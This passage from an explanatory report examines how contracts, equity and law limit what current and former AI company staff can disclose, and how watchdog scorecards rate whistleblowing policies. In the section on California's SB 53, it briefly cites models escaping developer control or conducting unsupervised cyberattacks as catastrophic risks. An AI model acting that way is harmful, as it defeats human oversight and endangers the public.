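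Barnes's account is slightly too strict, because a person can state a conclusion without giving the evidence. Two former employees, for example, did not need test results to judge a company's or an industry's attitudes. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit in late September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon, after leaving Anthropic, complained that people in the industry sometimes use excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

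A former employee who can't publish a company's internal tests will find it harder to argue that a particular model is unsafe. The company can reply that its tests found no problem and publish only the ones that support it. Readers may then think the former employee has a strong opinion but no evidence.

A release may also leave in place the clause that keeps the agreement's terms secret. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received the company's release and wanted to say so publicly, but noticed that they still couldn't acknowledge the agreement had existed. They asked the human resources department for permission and got it. Others may not have thought to ask, which could partly explain why so few people have confirmed a release.

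### Mutual clauses

OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement clauses were mutual. Kelsey Piper, the reporter who exposed the exit papers, wrote in 2024 that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was one of them. She thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI, probably were too. If she was right about Anthropic, people running one leading AI company had promised not to criticise another where they had worked. The parties may have changed or ended these agreements since.

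### Shares that she can't sell alone

Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have sold it sooner, but opportunities to sell were infrequent. OpenAI also did not let her donate the equity or give it to another employee, so after making a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of it, she had to wait for a sale.

In May 2024 OpenAI promised not to cancel former staff's vested units, but the promise did not cover their right to take part in sales of those units. Excluding a well-known critic from a sale would attract attention, but a cautious person with most of her savings in OpenAI units may still not want to annoy the company that organises the sales.

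This kind of leverage exists only where the shares are private. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed on a stock exchange, so their former employees can normally sell vested shares without asking anyone. If OpenAI listed its shares, it would lose most of its leverage over former staff who hold them. Former staff who hold shares in any of these companies would still have a reason to keep quiet, because effective criticism could lower the value of their shares.

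### Notice periods and paid time out

Google DeepMind can keep departing staff from working for a competitor for up to a year, according to former employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider in 2025. TechSpot's summary of their accounts says the restriction usually lasts six months for researchers and engineers on important projects such as the Gemini models, and a year for some senior researchers. Some departing staff spend the time on "garden leave", when they receive full pay but may not work elsewhere. Google responded that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

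None of this forbids criticism directly, but garden leave can delay it. Under English law, a person on garden leave normally remains an employee until her notice period ends. Google's updated terms for new hires removed the ban on criticism only for the period after employment ends. A senior researcher who spends a year on garden leave could therefore remain under the ban for a year after she stops work. A non-compete that starts after her employment ends would not extend the ban. The press accounts don't distinguish between the two, so someone leaving DeepMind would have to check which of them her contract contains.

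The delay matters more in AI than in most industries because, by the time a former employee can speak, the company may have replaced the model she was worried about. The delay also makes her harder to employ. One former DeepMind employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

Non-competes are much less of a threat to a researcher in California, because the state doesn't enforce them. TechRepublic reports that California extended its ban in 2023 to agreements made elsewhere, and that some of DeepMind's British staff had considered moving there. British courts enforce a non-compete if it is a reasonable way to protect the employer's legitimate interests.

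### Documents

A company that has lifted its ban on criticism can still sue former employees it accuses of taking information when they left, as xAI sued Xuechen Li. This can affect critics, who need evidence to show that a company misled the public, because the company may regard their copies as stolen.

A guide for whistleblowers in the EU by Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AIWI) advises people who need to preserve evidence to photograph it with a personal device instead of taking screenshots on work equipment. It also warns that improperly removing or deleting files could weaken a person's legal protection. Photographing a confidential test report might itself breach a confidentiality agreement, so a whistleblower should first follow the guide's advice to see a lawyer before disclosing anything.

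Barnes suggested in 2024 that an AI company might enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against people who criticise it. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI dismissed the researchers in October 2026, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it was treating critics more strictly. Such a motive is hard to prove, because a company may pursue someone for criticising it even when that person did break the rules.

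### Pressures outside the contract

Barnes ranked AI companies' informal power just after confidentiality. A company might become less keen to collaborate with a critic on research, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. Barnes gave no particular incidents, but these pressures are plausible in a small field where people often work with former colleagues. A prospective employer can call the critic's old manager, and the critic may never learn what the manager said.

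Former staff may also keep quiet because a spouse still works at the company they left. In the San Francisco Bay Area, spouses often both work in AI, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. In Britain, Sofia Liguori said her colleagues at DeepMind feared "putting their career at risk", IBTimes UK reports.

Some former staff also have professional reasons for restraint. Jacob Hilton, who had signed OpenAI's papers, pointed out that people who work on AI policy or safety evaluation usually avoid disparaging a company so that they don't seem partisan. This can be a good reason, because an evaluator who often attacks a company will have trouble persuading people that her reports on it are fair. She also needs companies to trust her with unreleased models. An outsider can't tell whether she is quiet to stay neutral or because she fears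 losing access.

Criticism doesn't necessarily end a career. AIWI reports that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both signed *A Right to Warn* after leaving OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda signed it while at Google DeepMind and still runs a research team there. But these are well-regarded researchers, and a competitor has little reason to mind criticism of OpenAI. An engineer unknown outside her old team might find it harder to get hired.

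### What the law protects whatever the contract says

California's SB 53 limits confidentiality clauses. A company that has trained one of the largest AI models may not make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or specified people inside the company, according to the text on FindLaw. LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained a model that large by January 2026, though others probably have since.

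A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few people on the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors aren't covered, although AI companies often use them to test models.

The danger must also be very large. The covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the definitions on FindLaw limit to a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be

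- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

If a person directs the model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk doesn't meet the second condition, however much damage the attack might do.

Staff can also report breaches of the law, which is often easier than proving a danger. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach to a government agency, and SB 53 bars AI developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. LawAI concludes that the law now protects staff who correct such statements, but only if they do so by telling the authorities.

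SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't mention former employees. California's general whistleblower law applies "even if the activity involved a former employer", according to CalChamber's *whistleblower protections*, guidance from the state's chamber of commerce. This most clearly helps someone whose new employer punishes her over events at her old one. A former safety researcher could also argue that, because she was a covered employee when she signed her contract, SB 53 stops her old company from enforcing it against her for reporting to the Attorney General. That argument seems reasonable, but a court would have to accept it.

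Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses almost the same definitions. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients, but its whistleblower section doesn't mention former employees either. The agency must let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so a former employee could do that, but the law doesn't say that such a report overrides her confidentiality agreement.

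An Illinois provision may protect more than the Californian law does. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith, and it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. Most of the neighbouring provisions name a public body, a court or a manager as the recipient. An employee could therefore argue that this one covers a disclosure to a newspaper, although a former employee would again have to show that it applies to her.

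The EU is much clearer about former staff. Koivula and Koch explain that its Whistleblowing Directive covers people who report a breach after their job has ended, as well as contractors and job applicants. Under Article 24, no agreement can waive these rights. Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on the same day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, for instance by protecting a powerful model inadequately against hackers, but she doesn't have to predict fifty deaths.

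The EU's protection applies only if EU law governs the former employee's working relationship, which it doesn't under most American or British contracts. DeepMind's staff in London must rely on Britain's section 43J instead. Anyone with a professional connection to an AI model provider, including a former employee, can still use the AI Office's reporting tool, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that this includes workers in the US, but that the Office can't protect them from retaliation.

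These laws offer much less protection to someone who publishes a post or gives an interview. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The EU protects it only in limited cases, for instance when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report within three months. Even then, the whistleblower may reveal trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest.

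### Suppose a published safety claim is misleading

A hypothetical company in California publishes a report stating that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A safety researcher who has since left the company, without taking any documents, remembers an unpublished test in which the model gave a good deal of help. The company has released her from its ban on criticism, but her confidentiality agreement still binds her.

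| What she might disclose | To the public | To California's Attorney General | To her own lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| That she doesn't believe the claim | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| That an unpublished test contradicts it | Probably a breach of contract | Probably protected, if the law covers former staff | Allowed in confidence |
| What the test found | A breach of contract | Probably protected, if the law covers former staff | Allowed in confidence |

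In public, a former employee can argue from the company's own report. She might point out that the company used too few testers or gave them too little time, and call on it to publish everything it has. She can't safely say that she knows of a test that contradicts the report, because even without giving any figures, she would reveal that the test exists. If the company replies that it stands by its findings, she has no good answer she is allowed to give.

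She can tell the Attorney General much more. She would probably do better to report a misleading statement than a dangerous model, even though SB 53 lists biological weapons among its catastrophic risks. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger if nobody has broken the law, but a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk itself breaks the law.

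Her belief can be mistaken as long as it is reasonable. The company may have tested an early version of the model and fixed the problem before release, or found a flaw in the test. If she knows of such an explanation, she should include it in her report. She could also send the report to the EU's AI Office if the company offers the model in the EU. The Office aims to tell people within fourteen working days whether it can handle a case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But because her contract is American, EU law would not protect her if the company sued her.

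She should therefore talk to a lawyer first, and she can be frank. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person, including a former employee, isn't liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't mention confidentiality contracts, so she should ask the lawyer early on whether hers could still make her liable.

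If she isn't sure that the test contradicts the report, she can use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, to put questions to independent experts anonymously and without disclosing confidential information. For instance, she could ask what kind of result would be inconsistent with the company's claim.

Barnes favoured a proposal by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, for dealing with this kind of problem while the researcher is still at the company. The company would mark certain public statements as especially reliable. Its staff could then anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display next to the statement. The researcher could have used this system to warn readers that the safety claim was incomplete.

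## How do watchdog scorecards rate the companies, and what do the scores miss?

Some watchdog groups publish scorecards that let outsiders compare AI companies without reading their contracts or policies. The most detailed one on whistleblowing is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

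In the Index, Google scored nine out of ten for stating that its contracts can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. About three months later, Andreas Kirsch posted the clause from his Google DeepMind agreement that forbids him from ever criticizing Google. The score may still be accurate, since a company can allow reports about safety and still forbid criticism in general. But it doesn't mean that former employees can speak freely.

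### How the institute turns evidence into grades

The Index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas. Three of the indicators concern whistleblowing:

- how much of its whistleblowing policy a company has published,
- how good that policy is, and
- how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

All three belong to an area called governance and accountability, along with an indicator on the company's legal structure.

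The institute's researchers collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered these questions, while Google replied only that nothing had changed since the previous year. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section. xAI had answered the previous survey but did not return this one.

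Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in the areas they each knew best. The institute told them roughly what each letter should mean, but they decided how much each indicator counted. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

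Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. An outsider can't tell how much the whistleblowing evidence contributed to these grades, because the institute set no weights and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. This limitation matters more for private contracts, where a company's own description may be the only evidence, than for published policies, which anyone can read.

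### Who has published a whistleblowing policy?

By June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Google and Meta describe their reporting channels and promise no retaliation in public codes of conduct. In late 2025 Google told the institute that its code of conduct was a public whistleblowing policy. The researchers disagreed and gave it two out of ten for accessibility. Meta has a fuller policy for its staff but keeps it private. xAI has published no policy, and the French developer Mistral says only that it has one.

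This part of the Index is the easiest to trust, because anyone can check whether a document is online, but it gives the least information about contracts. A company can publish an excellent policy on reporting problems and still keep its exit papers secret.

### The scores for policy quality

The institute's researchers judged the quality of whistleblowing policies by scoring each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items. They took most of the items from international standards, including the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and added some about AI. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protections for whistleblowers, investigations, oversight of the whistleblowing system, and AI safety. The panel received these scores as part of its evidence.

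To score well on the item about contracts, a company must state explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements "cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing".

| Company | Average for policy quality | Score on the contracts item | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | Published policy |
| Google | 5.6 | 9 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | Published policy |
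| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | Survey answers from 2025 |

A company could get full marks on the contracts item while forbidding its former staff to criticise how it treats them or its military deals. The item clearly covers only one of the hypothetical researcher's five statements, (d), her report to a regulator about a danger. It may not cover a public statement that the company rushed a launch.

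A zero is also ambiguous, because the researchers gave no points where they had no information. xAI's zero therefore doesn't establish that its contracts silence anyone. Meta's zero may likewise mean only that the researchers found no such statement, although the company's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams gives other reasons to worry about its contracts.

The top three companies have similar averages but scored differently on individual items. OpenAI scored ten for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days, while Anthropic and Google scored zero. The scores were reversed for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies. All three scored zero on every item about whether a company checks that its whistleblowing system works, for instance by tracking how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation.

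### What the companies said about their contracts

The Future of Life Institute asked each company whether any of its employment, separation or settlement agreements contained confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns. It gave them four answers to choose from, ranging from no such restrictions to restrictions that the company enforces. The previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) includes the replies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

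Anthropic answered that it had no such restrictions. This is hard to take literally, because its staff presumably still owe it ordinary confidentiality. It may have thought the question was about bans on criticism.

OpenAI answered that its clauses left people free to go to a regulator or report internally, though its confidentiality clauses could affect "some forms of public disclosure". It said it had no non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements with particular people. It repeated this in 2026, so at least some mutual clauses of the kind it declined to lift in 2024 probably still bind people.

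OpenAI gave a more informative answer than Anthropic, but in 2025 it scored seven on the contracts item and Anthropic scored ten. A company that interprets the question generously can therefore score higher than one that explains what its contracts restrict.

The averages matter less to former staff than whether a company says its whistleblowing policy protects them from retaliation. The institute asked each company which people its policy protects, and gave former employees as one of the options. Anthropic and Google selected it in 2025. OpenAI did not select it in 2025 or 2026, although in 2026 it added outside research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower. OpenAI's policy may still protect former staff in practice, and the law may protect them whatever the policy says. But OpenAI scored seven out of ten for the range of people covered, and readers can't tell from that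 score that former employees were the group it left out.

xAI told the institute in 2025 that it protected outside disclosures only if they went to a competent regulator. Asked which of seven forms of retaliation its policy explicitly prohibited, including dismissal and legal action, it chose "none of the above".

### Google as a test

Google's score of nine on the contracts item is based on its 2025 answers, because it told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed. In 2025, it chose the same answer as OpenAI on restrictive contracts, saying that the clauses limited only public disclosure and that people were "explicitly unrestricted" in reporting internally or to a regulator.

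Ten months before Kirsch posted his clause, a careful reader could therefore have known that Google's contracts restricted what staff could say in public, but not that one of them banned criticism for life. The question covers both confidentiality and criticism, so a company that only required staff to protect its secrets could have given the same answer. OpenAI used the comment box to distinguish the two, and Google left it blank.

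Kirsch says his clause had no exemption for protected disclosures, which seems inconsistent with "explicitly unrestricted". The discrepancy could be innocent. The exemption may be in another document, such as an internal whistleblowing policy. The institute also asked companies whose whistleblowing policies differ by region to answer for the one that covers most of their frontier AI staff, so Google's answer may not refer to its British contracts. Or whoever filled in the survey may not have known about the clause, as many of the staff who signed it apparently didn't.

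Google's answer may also have been correct as a description of British law, which protects such reports whatever the contract says.

The institute could have asked separately whether a company bans criticism, whether the ban covers true statements and opinions, and when it ends. The answers would have been more useful to a former employee, and a false one would have embarrassed the company if the contract later leaked.

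### How much could the clause change Google's score?

If the institute had known about the clause and given Google zero instead of nine on the contracts item, the effect on Google's overall score would have depended on how the institute combines the 29 items. It doesn't explain its method, but its published figures make the method fairly clear. Averaging the items within each of the five groups, and then averaging the groups, gives Anthropic 5.7, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, which match the published figures. The same method reproduces the 2025 averages of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A simple average of all 29 items would instead give Anthropic 5.9, OpenAI 5.8 and Meta 4.9.

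The contracts item is one of seven in its group. Cutting its score from nine to zero would lower the group's average by 9 ÷ 7, or about 1.29 points. The group is one of five, so the overall average would fall by 1.29 ÷ 5, or about 0.26. Google would drop from 5.6 to 5.4, level with OpenAI.

A company's answer on contracts therefore makes up one thirty-fifth of its average for policy quality. Each item on investigations makes up one twenty-fifth, because that group has only five items. A company can gain 0.4 points by starting to promise that it will acknowledge reports within a week, more than it could by going from zero to full marks on contracts. An acknowledgement is useful, but few whistleblowers would choose it over a contract that lets them speak.

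A likely clerical error has nearly as large an effect as the clause would. Google scored ten on all four AI safety items in 2026, but the institute printed their average as nine, the same as in 2025. Correcting it to ten would raise Google's overall average from 5.6 to 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's. The printed averages for xAI and Mistral don't match their item scores either, and OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the main table but a C+ in the text. These errors are small, but they are a good reason not to treat a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 as meaningful.

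This arithmetic doesn't apply to the letter grades, because reviewers could ignore the policy scores or treat the lifetime ban as decisive. In 2026, Google averaged higher than OpenAI on policy quality but received a lower grade for governance.

### Scores that changed when the policy didn't

Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, Google's average score for policy quality rose from 4.9 to 5.6, although Google had reported no changes. Its score on the contracts item rose from 7 to 9, while OpenAI, which had picked the same answer as Google on that question, stayed at 7. Google's score for protecting whistleblowers' identity rose from 2 to 8, and its score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0.

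The institute doesn't explain these changes. Its researchers may have reread the evidence more carefully or applied a different standard, and either would be reasonable. But there is little sign that Google improved its policy, and someone who compared the two editions would conclude that it had.

Google said in its 2025 answers that it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90. The researchers still gave it zero for acknowledgement and two for feedback within three months, in both editions. Full marks on both items would have raised its 2026 average by 0.72, nearly three times as much as the lifetime clause could have lowered it. It is unclear why the researchers accepted Google's word on contracts but apparently not on deadlines.

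Anthropic's score for protecting responsible disclosure to the media fell from ten in 2025 to zero in 2026, after it published its policy. In 2025 it had told the institute that it protected disclosures outside the company in all the listed circumstances. In 2026 the main evidence was the policy itself, and the researchers most likely looked for this protection in the text and didn't find it. Google, which has published no such policy, kept its score of ten.

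A company can thus lose points by letting people check its claims. Anthropic's score on the contracts item fell from ten to nine, but its overall average rose from 4.7 to 5.7, partly because it gained full marks for making the policy accessible.

Meta's average more than doubled, from 2.2 to 4.7, after it answered the survey for the first time in at least two editions. Much of the gain came from AI safety, where its scores rose from zero on every item to ten on three of the four. One of those tens was for protecting people who report breaches of the company's AI safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute records that Meta was still developing its procedure for reporting such breaches, so the researchers seem to have given it credit for unfinished work.

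The panel's governance grades did not follow the companies' averages. OpenAI's average rose from 4.8 to 5.4, but its grade fell from a C+ to a C. xAI's average stayed at 1.0, and its grade fell from a D to an F. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, which may explain some of the change in grades.

### The record of how companies treat critics

The third whistleblowing indicator covers what companies have done, based on evidence such as known whistleblowing cases, departures over safety, and how a company uses and enforces its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. The institute's description of good practice includes a public promise not to enforce old agreements on safety topics, no credible case of retaliation in the past two years, and an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear.

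Meta did worst here among the leading American companies. One reviewer wrote that its grade was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement", a reference to the arbitration against Wynn-Williams. Her case therefore counted against Meta even though the company had already scored zero on the contracts item.

OpenAI's new entry in 2026 covers the dismissal of an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, and the company said it had fired her for sexual discrimination. The entry also covers the 2024 dispute over exit papers.

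Google's entry includes very different kinds of cases. An AI engineer at DeepMind claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes this. In another case, a sales employee reported a manager for showing clients a nude photograph of his wife, and a judge dismissed her claims. In a third, a cloud director complained about a supervisor's drinking. These cases may be relevant to how Google treats complaints, but they reveal little about whether an AI researcher can criticise the company after leaving.

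Anthropic's entry is short and favourable. It says that the company publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 and reports no known whistleblower or retaliation cases since mid-2025. It doesn't mention that some of the earlier agreements, including Neel Nanda's, were secret. Someone who read only this entry would think that Anthropic had renounced a bad practice, but wouldn't learn that the company had used it.

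The institute also cites a case from Alibaba, about which little else is known. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but that November it fired her too, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. It also fired ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. She was still an employee when she spoke out, so the case doesn't settle what Alibaba's former staff may say.

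The researchers found no incidents involving DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. All three companies got an F for governance.

A lack of known incidents is weak evidence that a company lets former staff speak freely, because a contract that silences people effectively also hides the problem until somebody breaks it or refuses to sign. If a scorecard had been published in early 2024, before OpenAI's exit papers leaked, the company's record on exit terms would have looked as clean as Mistral's does now.

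Once a clause becomes public, it could affect a company's grade by far more than 0.26 of a point on policy quality, because reviewers can give the record as much weight as they like. They could mark Google down heavily for the lifetime ban in a later edition. The 2026 edition was also published too early to count OpenAI's October dismissals, or the promise about employee agreements in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect that July.

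### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's ratings

AIWI, the Berlin whistleblowing group, rates something narrower. On the page for its campaign to get companies to publish their policies, AIWI's *AI Companies*, it gives each of six developers a level for transparency:

- Level 0 means that a company discloses little more than that it has a policy.
- Level 1 means that the policy is public in enough detail to assess, including who it protects and how investigations work.
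- Level 2 means that the company also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how many led to complaints of retaliation, and whether the people who made them were satisfied.

Only OpenAI reaches Level 1. AIWI puts Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral at Level 0, and nobody at Level 2.

The page has no date, and its text seems to be older than Anthropic's published policy. Anthropic's rating may still be defensible, because its public document covers only one kind of breach and the company's broader whistleblowing policy remains internal. OpenAI has expanded its policy since the campaign began, but Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published full policies by June 2026.

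AIWI says it rates only transparency. A company could reach Level 1 with a bad policy, or Level 2 by publishing figures, even if they show that its whistleblowers are very unhappy. Contracts don't directly affect the ratings, so the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers doesn't lower the company's score.

AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, so companies lose nothing by publishing one. Companies such as Heineken and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. None of the six AI developers publishes statistics on whistleblowing cases, while 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study did.

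AIWI also interviewed current and former staff of AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. In an anonymous survey, one person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't say how many people it spoke to, and people who distrust their employer may be more likely to talk to a whistleblowing group. But the institute's researchers couldn't detect this fear by scoring a policy document, however carefully they did it.

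A comparison on AIWI's page suggests that a company's rating depends heavily on who does the rating. An evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed Google among the bottom three, while the institute ranked it second of nine on policy quality. The Dutch evaluation covered mostly ordinary large companies, so Google could be among the worst of those and still be better than most AI developers.

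AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality, so the two groups are not fully independent. If they agree about a company, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups working separately.

### Other scorecards

Two other projects are useful for different questions. SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rates the companies' published frameworks for managing AI risks, and the Future of Life Institute uses its list of indicators. AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what AI companies do to prevent catastrophes. According to the institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, while Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025. That was over a year ago, so unless he has revised it since, it doesn't reflect the Google clause, the newer whistleblowing policies or any other changes companies have made in that time.

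## How can an outsider check what a private contract says?

Scorecards depend heavily on companies' own descriptions of their contracts. For firmer evidence, an outsider can look for the contracts themselves or for people who have signed them. This table ranks the types of evidence by how well they show the wording of a clause, strongest first.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
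| Full contract | OpenAI's 2024 General Release | Other years, countries and ranks, negotiated versions, later releases |
| Published clause | The wording that Neel Nanda and Andreas Kirsch posted | Exceptions elsewhere in the contract or in other documents |
| Court filing | Sarah Wynn-Williams's complaint against Meta | Anything her lawyers didn't quote, and whether Meta still uses these terms |
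| Named account | Sofia Liguori's interview with the BBC | The exact wording, and whether colleagues signed the same thing |
| Company statement | Google's statement about new hires | The exact wording, the number of people affected, any exceptions |
| Survey answer | Anthropic's reply that it had no restrictions | How the company understood the question |
| Anonymous claim | Oliver Habryka's unnamed source | Almost everything, including whether the clause exists |

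The order would change if the aim were to learn how many people a clause binds. A leaked contract proves only what one person signed. Google's statement didn't quote the clause, but it suggested that the ban affected more than a few people, since a company is unlikely to rewrite its terms for new hires over a clause that only two researchers had signed. The statement is also more credible than most company statements because Google was admitting something awkward.

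An anonymous claim is much stronger if a reporter can check it against a contract. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that the Washington Post did this with the claims of two unnamed DeepMind employees. Habryka's readers could not check his claim against a contract until Nanda published his own.

Even a full copy of one contract may not show everything that former staff promised. Paragraphs 4 and 8 of OpenAI's General Release are marked only "intentionally left blank". The company had probably adapted a longer template, and other people's copies may have had text there. For instance, US law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age-discrimination claims, so their copies may have been different. The release also says that an attached confidentiality agreement from the employee's first days at the company stays in force,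 so an outsider would need to read that too.

General knowledge of the industry can also help. In *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz (2024) describes talking to a lawyer who drafts such agreements and would have been surprised if Anthropic did not use non-disparagement clauses. This was weeks before Habryka's accusation. The lawyer was roughly right, although Anthropic put the clause in severance agreements and did not tie it to vested equity.

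### The canary list

After OpenAI began releasing former staff in 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to establish who was still bound. It based its estimate of over 500 possible signatories on an admittedly incomplete spreadsheet of former employees, built partly with data from AI Watch, a website that tracks people working on AI safety. Anyone who was not bound could leave a comment or send an email to have their entry updated.

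The name comes from the warrant canary, a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If the company gets such an order, it takes the statement down, and readers can infer why. Former OpenAI staff had posted no such statements in advance, so the list relied on those who were free to speak doing so, which made everyone else's silence more noticeable.

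A footnote counts seven people who had publicly said that the terms did not apply to them, but it names only four: Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger. The last three had either not signed or never received the offer. Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot later told the compilers that they hadn't signed, which would bring the total to seven. Holden Karnofsky, a former member of OpenAI's board, also confirmed that he had not signed.

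These corrections suggest that the estimate of 500 was too high. The post had singled out at least nine former employees who now held prominent jobs, mostly in AI policy or safety evaluation. Three of the nine, Painter, Irving and Zwetsloot, had never signed, and Beth Barnes had signed but since been released. The nine are a small, non-random sample, but the compilers had clearly assumed too readily that former employees were bound.

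The compilers may also have overstated what the papers prohibited. They wrote that people who signed could not do anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton argued that the non-interference clause was meant only to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. On 1 June 2024 the compilers added his objection to the post and said they weren't confident he was wrong. His reading fits the text better, because the clause protects relationships with particular groups, such as suppliers and investors, and doesn't mention the company's value. A former employee who became a regulator probably wouldn't have violated the clause by writing a rule that cost OpenAI money.

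The ban on disparagement was a more realistic worry for people in such jobs. One participant in the discussion pointed out that an evaluation might count as disparaging if it was more critical of OpenAI than of its competitors. Even if the ban never affected an evaluator's work, the evaluator would struggle to convince anyone of that, especially while keeping the ban secret.

Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter, thought the compilers were wrong to infer that OpenAI had left many people out of the releases because few had publicly confirmed theirs. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She didn't think they belonged to any group that the company could have singled out. Many others also confirmed that they had been released, and nobody contacted her to say they had been left out. However, she found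 that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the release email and had to ask human resources for a release.

If OpenAI had released half of the people who signed, the chance that six picked at random had all been released would be about 2%. If it had released 80%, the chance would be about 26%. Piper's first six contacts therefore make it unlikely that OpenAI skipped half of the people who signed, but it could still have skipped one in five.

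### What does silence show?

An outsider can learn little from a former employee's silence if few of the people who are free to criticise the company say so. Suppose that 80 of 100 former employees are free to criticise it, 20 are bound not to, and bound people never say they are free. If 10% of the free people announce it, 8 speak up and 72 stay quiet, which leaves 92 silent people, of whom 20 are bound. Silence therefore raises the chance that someone is bound only from 20% to about 22%.

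If 90% of the free people announce it, only 8 of them stay quiet. The silent group shrinks to 28, of whom 20 are bound, and the chance rises to about 71%. In general, if *b* is the share of people who are bound and *s* is the share of free people who say so,

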